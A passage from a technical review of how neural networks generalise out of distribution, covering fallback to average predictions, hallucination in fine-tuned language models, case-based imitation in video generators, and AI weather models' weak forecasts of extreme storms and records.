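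Rocha and colleagues list three conditions that make a network more likely to fall back on the average answer: bounded outputs, normalisation layers and inputs with many dimensions. A network without normalisation that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs is more likely to continue a trend, as the networks fitted to x² did.

Softmax probabilities are bounded but can still approach 100%, so bounded outputs alone are not enough to make a model fall back on the average answer. Normalisation is not necessary either, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks with no normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales values using statistics from many examples) and with layer normalisation.

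Layer normalisation prevents outputs from growing without limit in an idealised setting. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the average output of infinitely wide networks bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights with equally low training loss can still give arbitrarily large outputs.

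In experiments with one input variable, Ziomek and colleagues found that the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off outside the range of the training data, whereas those of ordinary ReLU networks did not. They also trained networks to predict a measure of structural similarity on small proteins. When tested on larger proteins, the networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the ordinary network, although all of them did about equally well on small proteins. A bounded output can still be far from the average label. Ziomek and colleagues also point out that continuing the trend is sometimes correct.

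They also suggest why the number of input dimensions matters. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular, which makes the conditions for runaway growth unlikely. The similarity measure that governs an infinitely wide ReLU network is also almost constant unless the inputs are very large.

Even for ordinary images, the effect depends on the type of shift. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, a standard way of making adversarial inputs. The signal grew in every layer, and the outputs moved further from the constant solution. Altering images this way may produce inputs that line up unusually well with the weights.

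Random black and white specks had a similar effect on a network that estimated age from faces. Blurring the faces shrank the signal, but the specks enlarged it, and the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues think the network may have learned uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. A proxy is a feature that matches the intended one on most training examples but differs elsewhere.

Accidental matches may be common. According to *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), many out-of-distribution images receive high class scores because they happen to match particular directions in a network's features. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also build on evidence linking overconfidence to a few dominant directions in the features and weights. This evidence is compatible with the shrinking mechanism. If a layer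 amplifies only a few directions, an unfamiliar input produces a strong signal when it matches them and a weak one otherwise.

Transformers may depart from the mechanism more often. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) measured how much one layer of a language model enlarged its internal values. The typical factor was 1.22 for mathematics questions, which were close to the model's specialised training, and 8.49 for questions about religion. Almost all of the enlargement for religion was in one direction.

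In a model trained further on mathematics, removing five specially chosen layers raised accuracy on a less familiar set of questions from 36.7% to 44.1%. No removal helped on problems like those in its mathematics training. These experiments show that unfamiliar inputs can produce a larger internal signal, but they did not measure the distance from the average answer, and a transformer's normalisation can cancel an overall increase in the signal's size before it reaches the output. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal only in image networks.

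Networks also often return only partway to the average. For example, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 80% confidence on images of house numbers, compared with 10% for the constant solution. Rocha and colleagues warn that when a network does return to the average, people may be slower to notice the error, because an average value looks more plausible than one that grows without limit.

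### Choosing a cautious fallback

The optimal constant solution depends on the loss, so designers can choose a loss that makes it a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this with classifiers that could abstain. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained the networks with squared error to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

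For the 70/30 example, the average rewards are

A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5

B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−4) = −2.5

Abstain: 0

A network that falls back on these values abstains. On CIFAR-10, always answering with the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is again best. The fallback leads to abstaining only if no class makes up more than 80% of the training labels. If 90% of the labels were A, always answering A would earn an average of 0.5, and the network would fall back on confidently guessing A.

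Kang and colleagues compared the reward-predicting networks with ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, the furniture images and the two BREEDS datasets. Both received similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting networks abstained more, and their lead over the ordinary classifiers, which could not abstain, grew. The reward-predicting networks' rewards were fairly close to those of a reference method that used the shifted test data to adjust its confidence.

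A fairer comparison would have let an ordinary classifier abstain whenever its highest probability was below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards. The researchers tested such a rule only in the reference method. They say that better abstention methods probably exist and that they aimed to show how the choice of loss affects the fallback.

Another approach is to add artificial training inputs where data are missing. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) instead moved real training inputs step by step towards regions with less data. They then trained the network's uncertainty at these points to match a preset level. The added points don't need correct answers because they affect only the uncertainty, and the network learns its main predictions beforehand.

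In a simple example, artificial inputs just outside the data were enough to determine the model's uncertainty further out as well. This makes the method practical, since no one could fill all the empty space around a set of photographs with such inputs. The method requires an estimate of where the training data are dense, and a poor estimate can put the artificial inputs in the wrong places.

### Fine-tuned language models

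Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate, or give plausible but false answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a hallucinating model is also falling back on a default, which it learned from unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. These are examples that require facts the model did not learn in its first stage of training.

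The model can learn familiar examples by using what it already knows. On unfamiliar ones, it can still lower the loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. The best such blind guess is

P* = the distribution P that minimises Σ ℓ(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

where sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. This is the optimal constant solution again, calculated for part of the data. The model's output then follows the overall pattern of those answers, which is different from copying one specific training case.

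The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model released in 2023. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model answered it before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several copies, changing only the targets or rewards. For multiple-choice questions with options A to D, one copy learned from unfamiliar examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For another copy, half of those answers were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers approached an even spread, and the second's approached half B and half C.

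A model fine-tuned on the true answers to trivia questions gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the targets of the unfamiliar examples to "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often on less familiar questions. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets at random, the model gave that reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

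Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. A random guess among four options earns an average of −1.75, which is better than −3. When abstaining earned 0, the model abstained.

Longer answers require a way to score many facts. Developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is, but it can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models on answers scored by an automated fact-checker. The first used answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Some were correct but relied on facts Llama 2 had not learned, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The second used Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar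 subjects and scored low there, so it learned to rate unfamiliar claims more cautiously.

| Fine-tuning method | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward model greatly reduced false facts, while the number of true facts stayed about the same as with the standard one. Part of this advantage may have come from training the cautious reward model on the same kind of text that it later scored. Kang and colleagues also note that they fine-tuned models for single tasks, and that their account does not fully explain answers to partly familiar questions.

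In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the point about rewards to the whole field. They argue that most tests of language models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who optimise for high scores produce models that guess. They propose changing how the main tests are scored.

Other work points to limits in the blind-guess account of unfamiliar examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mostly using questions answered from memory and for mixing different types of knowledge in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models learn new facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning, as that account assumes, but that learning the new facts can increase errors about facts the models already knew.

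*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes this damage to overlap between new and old facts. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the city's name with a meaningless code avoided the problem, even with many new facts. Penalising changes in the model's existing outputs reduced the errors while letting it learn the new facts. Freezing some of the weights also reduced the errors, but the model did not retain the new facts.

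## A video generator trained without middle speeds

On unfamiliar images, the classifiers in the previous case drifted towards an average answer. A network that generates videos can instead imitate the training example most similar to its input, rather than apply a general rule. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) call this case-based generalisation in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They tested for it with simulated balls, whose correct motion follows from simple physics.

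### Learning motion from pixels

The simulated world is 10 units wide, and each video has 32 frames, one every tenth of a second. In the simplest task, uniform motion, a ball moves sideways at a constant speed. In the other two, a pair of balls collide head-on without losing energy, or a ball with some sideways speed falls under gravity. The network receives the first three frames and generates the other 29. Three frames are enough to work out a ball's speed, and for uniform motion the rest follows from

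next position = current position + speed × 0.1

The network has to learn this from pixels. It is a diffusion model, a common type of image and video generator. Training mixes each video V with random noise ε,

Vₜ = αₜV + βₜε

where α falls and β rises with the noise level t, and the network learns to undo the mixing. The loss is its squared error, averaged over the training videos and the noise. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the three given frames as a guide.

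Kang and colleagues trained the networks from scratch, so they knew exactly which motions the training data contained. A separate network first compressed the videos, but it preserved the balls' motion almost perfectly, so compression cannot explain the errors below.

### More data and larger networks

In the training videos, speeds ran from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The out-of-distribution tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii outside the training range, or both. A program located the balls in each generated frame and compared their speeds with the correct ones. For N balls and T usable frames, the error is

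e = (1/(N × T)) Σ |generated velocity − correct velocity|

Even the simulator's own videos score 0.010 on uniform motion, because the program measures positions imperfectly.

The largest network that the researchers trained at every data size had 310 million parameters (adjustable numbers). After training on 3 million videos of uniform motion, it had an error of 0.012 on familiar speeds and sizes, close to the best possible score. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427.

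More data did not reliably reduce the error on unfamiliar motions. A network with 90 million parameters had out-of-distribution errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. A network with 456 million parameters, trained only on the largest set of uniform-motion videos, did no better outside the training range. But on familiar motions, larger networks and more data steadily reduced the error in all three tasks.

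Kang and colleagues also tried giving the network the speeds and sizes directly in the collision task, as numbers or as a written description. Neither improved the results on familiar collisions. On unfamiliar ones, the numbers made the error slightly larger and the text made it much larger. The researchers suggest that the network overfitted to the extra inputs.

### The missing middle

The researchers made several training sets of 200,000 videos of balls moving at constant velocity, each set missing a range of middle speeds. In the most extreme set, the balls moved at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. The network then received three frames of a ball moving at a speed between those ranges. In the frames it generated, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two ranges.

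The network missed a straight-line rule, that the output speed should equal the input speed. The one-input network from the first case, given the speed as a number, could fill this gap perfectly by joining the two ranges. The video network's error also does not look like a return to the average. If both ranges supplied equally many videos, the average training speed was 2.5, so a network that fell back on the average would have been right about a ball moving at 2.5.

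When the gap was narrower, the network generated the correct speed for most of the missing values. It also did better when the researchers put part of the missing range back and kept the total at 200,000 videos, so the improvement came from covering more speeds rather than from more data. The researchers didn't vary the number of videos at each added speed, so the experiment doesn't show how few videos at a middle speed would have been enough.

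In the collision task, they removed square regions from the grid of possible starting speeds for the two balls. Conservation of momentum and energy determines the result. For balls of masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball's velocity after the collision is

v₁′ = [ (m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂ ] / (m₁ + m₂)

When training data surrounded the missing square, the network's errors there were small and comparable to those on familiar collisions. According to the project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, this was true even when the square was very large. The errors were large beyond the outer boundary of the training speeds.

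Kang and colleagues describe this as a difference between the inside and the outside of the convex hull. That can't be the whole explanation, because the middle speeds in the uniform-motion test also lay inside the hull, between 1 and 4. The results probably differ because a surrounded hole removes only combinations of speeds. A training set without collisions in which both balls have middle speeds still contains each of those speeds in collisions where the other ball is faster or slower. The training set for the uniform-motion test contained no middle speeds at all.

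### Balls that reverse direction

The researchers also tested whether the network would copy an example that was plainly wrong for the input. They trained one network on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. They trained a second on the same videos with some flipped horizontally, a common way of adding variety to image data, so its training set also included balls moving from right to left. They then showed both networks balls moving to the right at speeds of 1.0 to 2.5.

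The first network made the slow balls move right too fast. The second sometimes did the same, but occasionally made a ball reverse direction after the third frame and move left, which never happened in the training videos. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network treated the flipped videos as the closest match for a slow ball.

This explanation depends on how the network measures closeness. By velocity, a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. In pixels the difference is less clear, because a ball at speed 1 moves only 0.2 units over the three frames it is shown in, and the balls in the main experiments were at least 1.4 units across. The frames look much like those of a ball that is hardly moving, so they give little evidence of direction. Whichever measure the network uses, adding the flipped videos made a new kind of error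 possible. More varied data helps only if it covers what is missing, and the flipped videos included no slow speeds.

### Which features decide similarity

If a network copies similar cases, some features must matter more than others in deciding what is similar. Kang and colleagues compared colour, size, velocity and shape in pairs, using objects in uniform motion. To compare colour with shape, they trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so the blue ball became a blue square and the red square became a red ball. Shape was also the feature that changed when it was paired with size or velocity.

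The other comparisons were less one-sided. When the training set contained fast blue balls and slow red ones, a slow blue ball kept its colour but moved much faster than it should. When colour conflicted with size, the ball kept its colour and its size shifted slightly. When size conflicted with velocity, both were mostly preserved, with a slight advantage for size at extreme values. From most to least strongly preserved, the order is therefore colour, size, velocity, shape. In control tests with only red balls, where colour couldn't conflict with anything, the generated sizes and speeds were accurate.

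The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the network that compresses the videos with one from CogVideo, an existing video generator. Velocity again took priority over shape in all 1,400 test cases.

They think the order reflects how many pixels each feature changes. Recolouring a ball changes almost every pixel of it, whereas a ball covers 79% of a square of the same width, so turning one into the other changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball across its whole centre. After training on red balls and blue rings, the network sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. As the pixel explanation predicts, it no longer always preserved colour over shape.

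These tests show which features the network relies on, but they are weaker evidence that it copies individual cases. If all the red training objects are balls and all the blue ones are squares, the general rule "red objects are round" fits the data as well as "objects keep their shape." The training set contained no example that could distinguish the two rules, such as a red square that stayed square. A network that had learned the wrong general rule would produce the same videos as one that copied its closest training case.

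### How closely the output matches a training case

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared diffusion models with copying. They trained networks to draw a circle of a requested radius, using whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A system that copied the nearest training value would draw a radius of 20 when asked for 25. The networks drew 97% of their circles correctly at untrained radii within the training range, such as 12.5, but only about half outside that range. Above it, they usually succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27. Even where they failed, their circles were better than the nearest training size at every radius except 1, because they moved towards the requested size, though not far enough.

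More data did not extend this range. Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images while keeping the number of training steps about the same, and accuracy beyond the range changed no more than it did by chance.

In another test, they trained ten networks to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315° and then asked for the missing angles around 0°. The ten runs used the same data and design and differed only in their random numbers, but the results varied widely. Four networks drew the missing angles with an average error below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30° near 0°. All ten had learned the familiar angles, so the training data did not determine what they would do in the gap. Many larger experiments have enough computing power for only one run, which in this test could have suggested either that networks can fill the gap or that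 they can't.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues had more success when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. They used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and knock into one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives

C(8, 4) = 70

possible combinations. The researchers kept ten of these for testing and generated 100,000 videos for each training combination, varying the sizes and positions. The smallest training set had only six combinations, but these included every pair of the eight types at least once.

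Ten people watched the generated videos and judged, on first impression, whether the motion obeyed the laws of physics.

| Network | Training combinations | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

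The share of implausible videos on new combinations fell from 67% to 10%. Network size also mattered, unlike in the tests with unfamiliar speeds. The raters judged only plausibility, so a video they accepted could still differ from what the simulator would produce.

The number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of combinations, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Sethi and colleagues separated them using simple images with four shapes and eight colours. For a fixed total number of images, accuracy on new shape-colour pairs rose as the training set covered more pairs, even though each pair then had fewer examples. Adding images of the same pairs gave no consistent benefit. In a larger version of the test, accuracy on new pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared with about two colours in training, and 100% when it appeared with six or more. Accuracy also improved with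 coverage for most other pairs of features, but not for shape and number. Even with three quarters of those combinations in training, only 10% of the shapes were right, mostly because the objects touched and merged.

Some failures on new combinations look like copying from the training videos. In one test by Kang and colleagues, the training set showed collisions and bounces off a wall separately, and the red ball never appeared in a bounce. When a test video called for both events, the red ball sometimes disappeared after the collision. In most of the implausible PHYRE videos that the researchers noticed, objects also vanished or changed shape.

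### Building motion into the network

A different design can do much better outside the training range. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, returned to the same ball simulator with a network that represents each frame by a set of positions and sizes. It calculates velocities and accelerations from the first three frames and then repeats three steps:

new acceleration = old acceleration + f

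new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration

new position = old position + new velocity

Training determines only f, the change in acceleration, and the parts that convert between images and positions. Suppose a ball's positions in three frames are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Its velocity is 0.3 per frame and its acceleration is zero, so if f is zero, the next position is 1.9. The same steps give the right answer at any speed.

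Li, Liu and colleagues trained this network and a standard diffusion model on five kinds of motion at speeds of 1 to 4, and tested them at speeds from 0.05 to 6. The diffusion model's average position error rose from 0.086 on familiar inputs to 0.592 on unfamiliar ones, while the new network's rose only from 0.050 to 0.068.

The designers had already built most of the solution for uniform motion and free fall into the network, because the acceleration never changes and f can stay at zero. Collisions and bounces are a better test of what the network learned. After a collision with unfamiliar speeds or sizes, the network's position error was 0.112, compared with 0.431 for the diffusion model. These figures come from a single training run of each network. They are consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that graph networks extrapolated well when the architecture already contained the nonlinear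 part of the problem.

### A lamp in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues reported in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* that video generators can follow a physical law on unseen cases without such a design. They took six generators that other developers had trained on large video collections and trained them further on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss did not penalise violations of physics. The models received a first image and the ceiling's movement, then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, each continuing from the last.

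The lamp swings on a rigid rod. If θ is its angle, u the position of the ceiling, L the effective length of the pendulum and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ,  ω² = g/L

where ζ is a small damping constant and primes mark rates of change over time. For small swings, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the time per swing does not depend on how wide the swing is. Wider swings take longer:

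T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

with the widest angle θ₀ in radians. The time per swing increases by about 7% between 10° and 60°. A model that reproduced only the common small swings would miss this effect, which accounted for just 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos.

Five of the six models reproduced it after receiving two seconds of correct motion. To check that the models weren't copying the timing of those two seconds, the researchers replaced that motion with a swing that had the wrong timing but ended in the same position. Most of the effect remained. About 1% of the two-second training pieces included swings beyond 45°, so wide swings were rare in the training data but not absent.

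Another test did go outside the training data, which covered lamps with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. In four of the models, the lamps nearly always swung as if their lengths lay outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan, the most accurate model, had a typical length error of at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14% to 17%. Li, Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the case-based imitation that Kang and colleagues reported.

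The two sets of measurements are compatible because the experiments differ. Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above the training maximum, whereas the longest lamp was about 17% longer than any in training. Sethi and colleagues' circles also stayed correct about 20% past the largest training size. The lamp models received two seconds of motion in the timing test, while the ball models received three frames.

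Earlier training also seems to matter. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on the lamp videos. On familiar types of case, they were about twice as accurate as Wan. But the lamp lengths in their videos extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 trials, compared with all 36 for Wan. When an image showed three lamps, the small networks merged them into one in the centre, where every training video had its lamp. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate.

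Pretraining does not guarantee success, however. Kang and colleagues also trained Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained video generator, on uniform motion, and its error rose from 0.05 on familiar motions to 0.91 outside the range. It did worse than their own network even on familiar motions, which they attribute to the difference between internet videos and simple moving shapes. The result is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining can do. The lamp study does contradict the broader claim that video generators cannot learn physical laws from video alone.

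The pretrained models still had their own fallbacks. Given a single image of a lamp at 60°, with no earlier motion to continue, Hunyuan left the lamp motionless in the air. In training, every lamp had started at rest. The same model swung the lamp correctly after seeing two seconds of real motion, so it had learned the law but did not apply it to an unfamiliar starting position. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found a similar mismatch between what video models compute and what they show. Simple linear readouts of the internal values of three pretrained models could distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. For the best model, a version of Wan, the readouts were right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A readout shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to generate the next frame.

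Position on the screen caused errors too. Li, Wang and colleagues moved the lamp's hanging point 750 millimetres off centre. Wan and one other model followed the shift, but the other four placed the lamp too close to the centre, typically by 75 to 288 millimetres. When the researchers gave Hunyuan the video of the moving ceiling through a more direct input, it also followed the shift, even though it had no off-centre training examples.

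## A weather model trained without strong storms

An AI weather model extends a sequence much as a video generator does, but each frame describes the whole atmosphere. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. Gray swans are physically possible events absent from the historical record.

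### Six hours at a time

The model was FourCastNet, from the chip company Nvidia. It receives 20 atmospheric variables, including wind and pressure, at grid points about 28 kilometres apart, and outputs the same variables six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t))

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere and M is the network. A five-day forecast repeats this step 20 times, using each output as the next input. FourCastNet contains no equations of air motion. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The training data ran from 1979 to 2015, which is about 54,000 snapshots.

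A tropical cyclone, known as a hurricane in the Atlantic, is a storm that rotates around a centre of low pressure. Air that circles the centre tends to fly outwards, and the higher pressure outside pushes it back in. Well above the surface, these effects nearly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20° latitude and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 25 metres per second requires Z to fall by 1.4 metres per kilometre towards the centre, and a wind of 50 metres per second requires it to fall by 5.4 metres per kilometre. Strong winds therefore require a deep drop in pressure, so the central pressure is a measure of a storm's strength.

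Meteorologists rank hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5. ERA5 understates the strength of storms, so Sun and colleagues counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least 12 hours. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa. Twenty storms from 2018 to 2023 met this definition.

### Removing the strong storms

The researchers prepared five training sets:

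| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Random removal | The same number, but none with strong storms |
| No strong western Pacific storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in that ocean's tropics |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in that ocean's tropics |

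The 988 hPa limit roughly marks the start of Category 3, and applying it throughout the tropics removed a quarter of the data. For each training set, Sun and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights. They ran each network on each of the 20 Category 5 storms from 51 slightly different initial states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set for each choice of starting time.

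Some forecasts started a day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa. The networks trained on the full set followed the storms' growth fairly well but consistently predicted storms that were too weak. Removing a random quarter of the training data gave similar results, so having less data did little harm by itself. The networks trained without strong storms had some success on the first day. Then their predicted storms grew much more slowly near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa.

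Other forecasts started a day after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, so even the first input was outside the training data. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken, although the real one was still strengthening. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, according to Sun and colleagues. With the full or randomly reduced training set, almost all forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly. None of these forecasts went below 980 hPa in five days, and nothing in them indicated that they were wrong.

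Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem either. The networks trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did. They were also about as accurate on weaker cyclones and on weather in general, both globally and in the tropics. The winds that steer a cyclone are large-scale and common, so a network can learn them without training on strong storms.

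How the researchers removed the storms may help explain where the forecasts stalled. Part of FourCastNet's training compares its output with the next two snapshots, so they also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong storm. No remaining example showed a tropical storm deepening past 988 hPa. Those examples all fit the true laws of motion, but they also fit a rule that storms stop deepening near 988 hPa. The networks' forecasts were closer to the second rule, much as the video generator showed balls moving at speeds closer to those in its training set.

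### Which storms count as similar

The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from middle-latitude cyclones such as the winter storms of Europe and North America. These examples didn't help the model with strong tropical storms.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the storms work. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its fastest winds are near the centre. A mid-latitude cyclone grows from temperature contrasts across a large region, and its winds are distributed differently. Wind speed rises clearly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa in the tropical data, but the relationship is much weaker in the mid-latitude data, where very low pressure often occurs with light winds.

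Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms there would strengthen. For three of them, the forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also predicted strengthening in that ocean, and many forecasts in both tests reached pressures well below 970 hPa. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

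The results suggest that the network treats two storms as similar when their winds, pressure and other variables develop together in similar ways. Equal pressure is not enough, and distance on the map matters less. Li, Rubungo and colleagues found a comparable effect with materials: leaving out magnesium created a much smaller gap for the network than leaving out oxygen.

The transfer between oceans was only partial. The western Pacific accounted for about half of the strong storms in the data, so removing them also left far fewer examples overall. The extra error could come from this scarcity or from real differences between the oceans. Sun and colleagues also did not train a network with only a few strong storms, so we can't tell from the experiment how few would have been enough.

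### Record-breaking weather

Researchers who test finished models cannot choose what the training data left out, so they look for events beyond the historical range. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately.

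The AI models were mostly better than the physics-based model at forecasting weather in general, but worse at forecasting record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme training value.

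Two replies from October 2026 dispute this reading. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes that forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the mean is too low, on average, for the days that turn out to be extremely hot.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a day's departure from normal temperature is y = m + e, where m is the predictable part, e is unpredictable, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The perfect average forecast is m. If m accounts for a share ρ of the variation, then among days with departure y,

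average forecast = ρy, average shortfall = (1 − ρ)y

With ρ = 0.9, the forecast is 1 degree too low on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above normal. The shortfall grows steadily without limit, even when the training data has no gaps.

Because selecting extreme outcomes can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also compared the operational version of GraphCast with the physics-based model on events that both had forecast as records. The physics-based model still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. The AI models more consistently made larger errors on observed wind records.

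Probabilistic models avoid most of the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, both from Google, on record heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, and 11–21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, although the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

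Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar advantage for four AI ensembles on heat and cold, but mixed results on wind. They also showed that a better score does not always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. WeatherNext 2 improved on heat records two days ahead mainly by giving fewer false alarms, with about 99% of the improvement coming from cases in which no record occurred.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) offers separate evidence against a hard cap. It applied the same statistical recalibration to single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi and the physics-based model. After recalibration, the AI forecasts contained the most information about extremes, including records, in most settings. Recalibration can correct forecasts that are too low, but it could not recover differences that a hard cap had erased.

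A local record may also be familiar to a model trained on the whole world, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note. A record temperature in London may be an ordinary summer temperature in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar events had occurred elsewhere. This is consistent with the transfer between oceans. The record studies therefore test a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, whereas the storm-removal experiment created a known gap in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record.

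### Why newer models still make storms too weak

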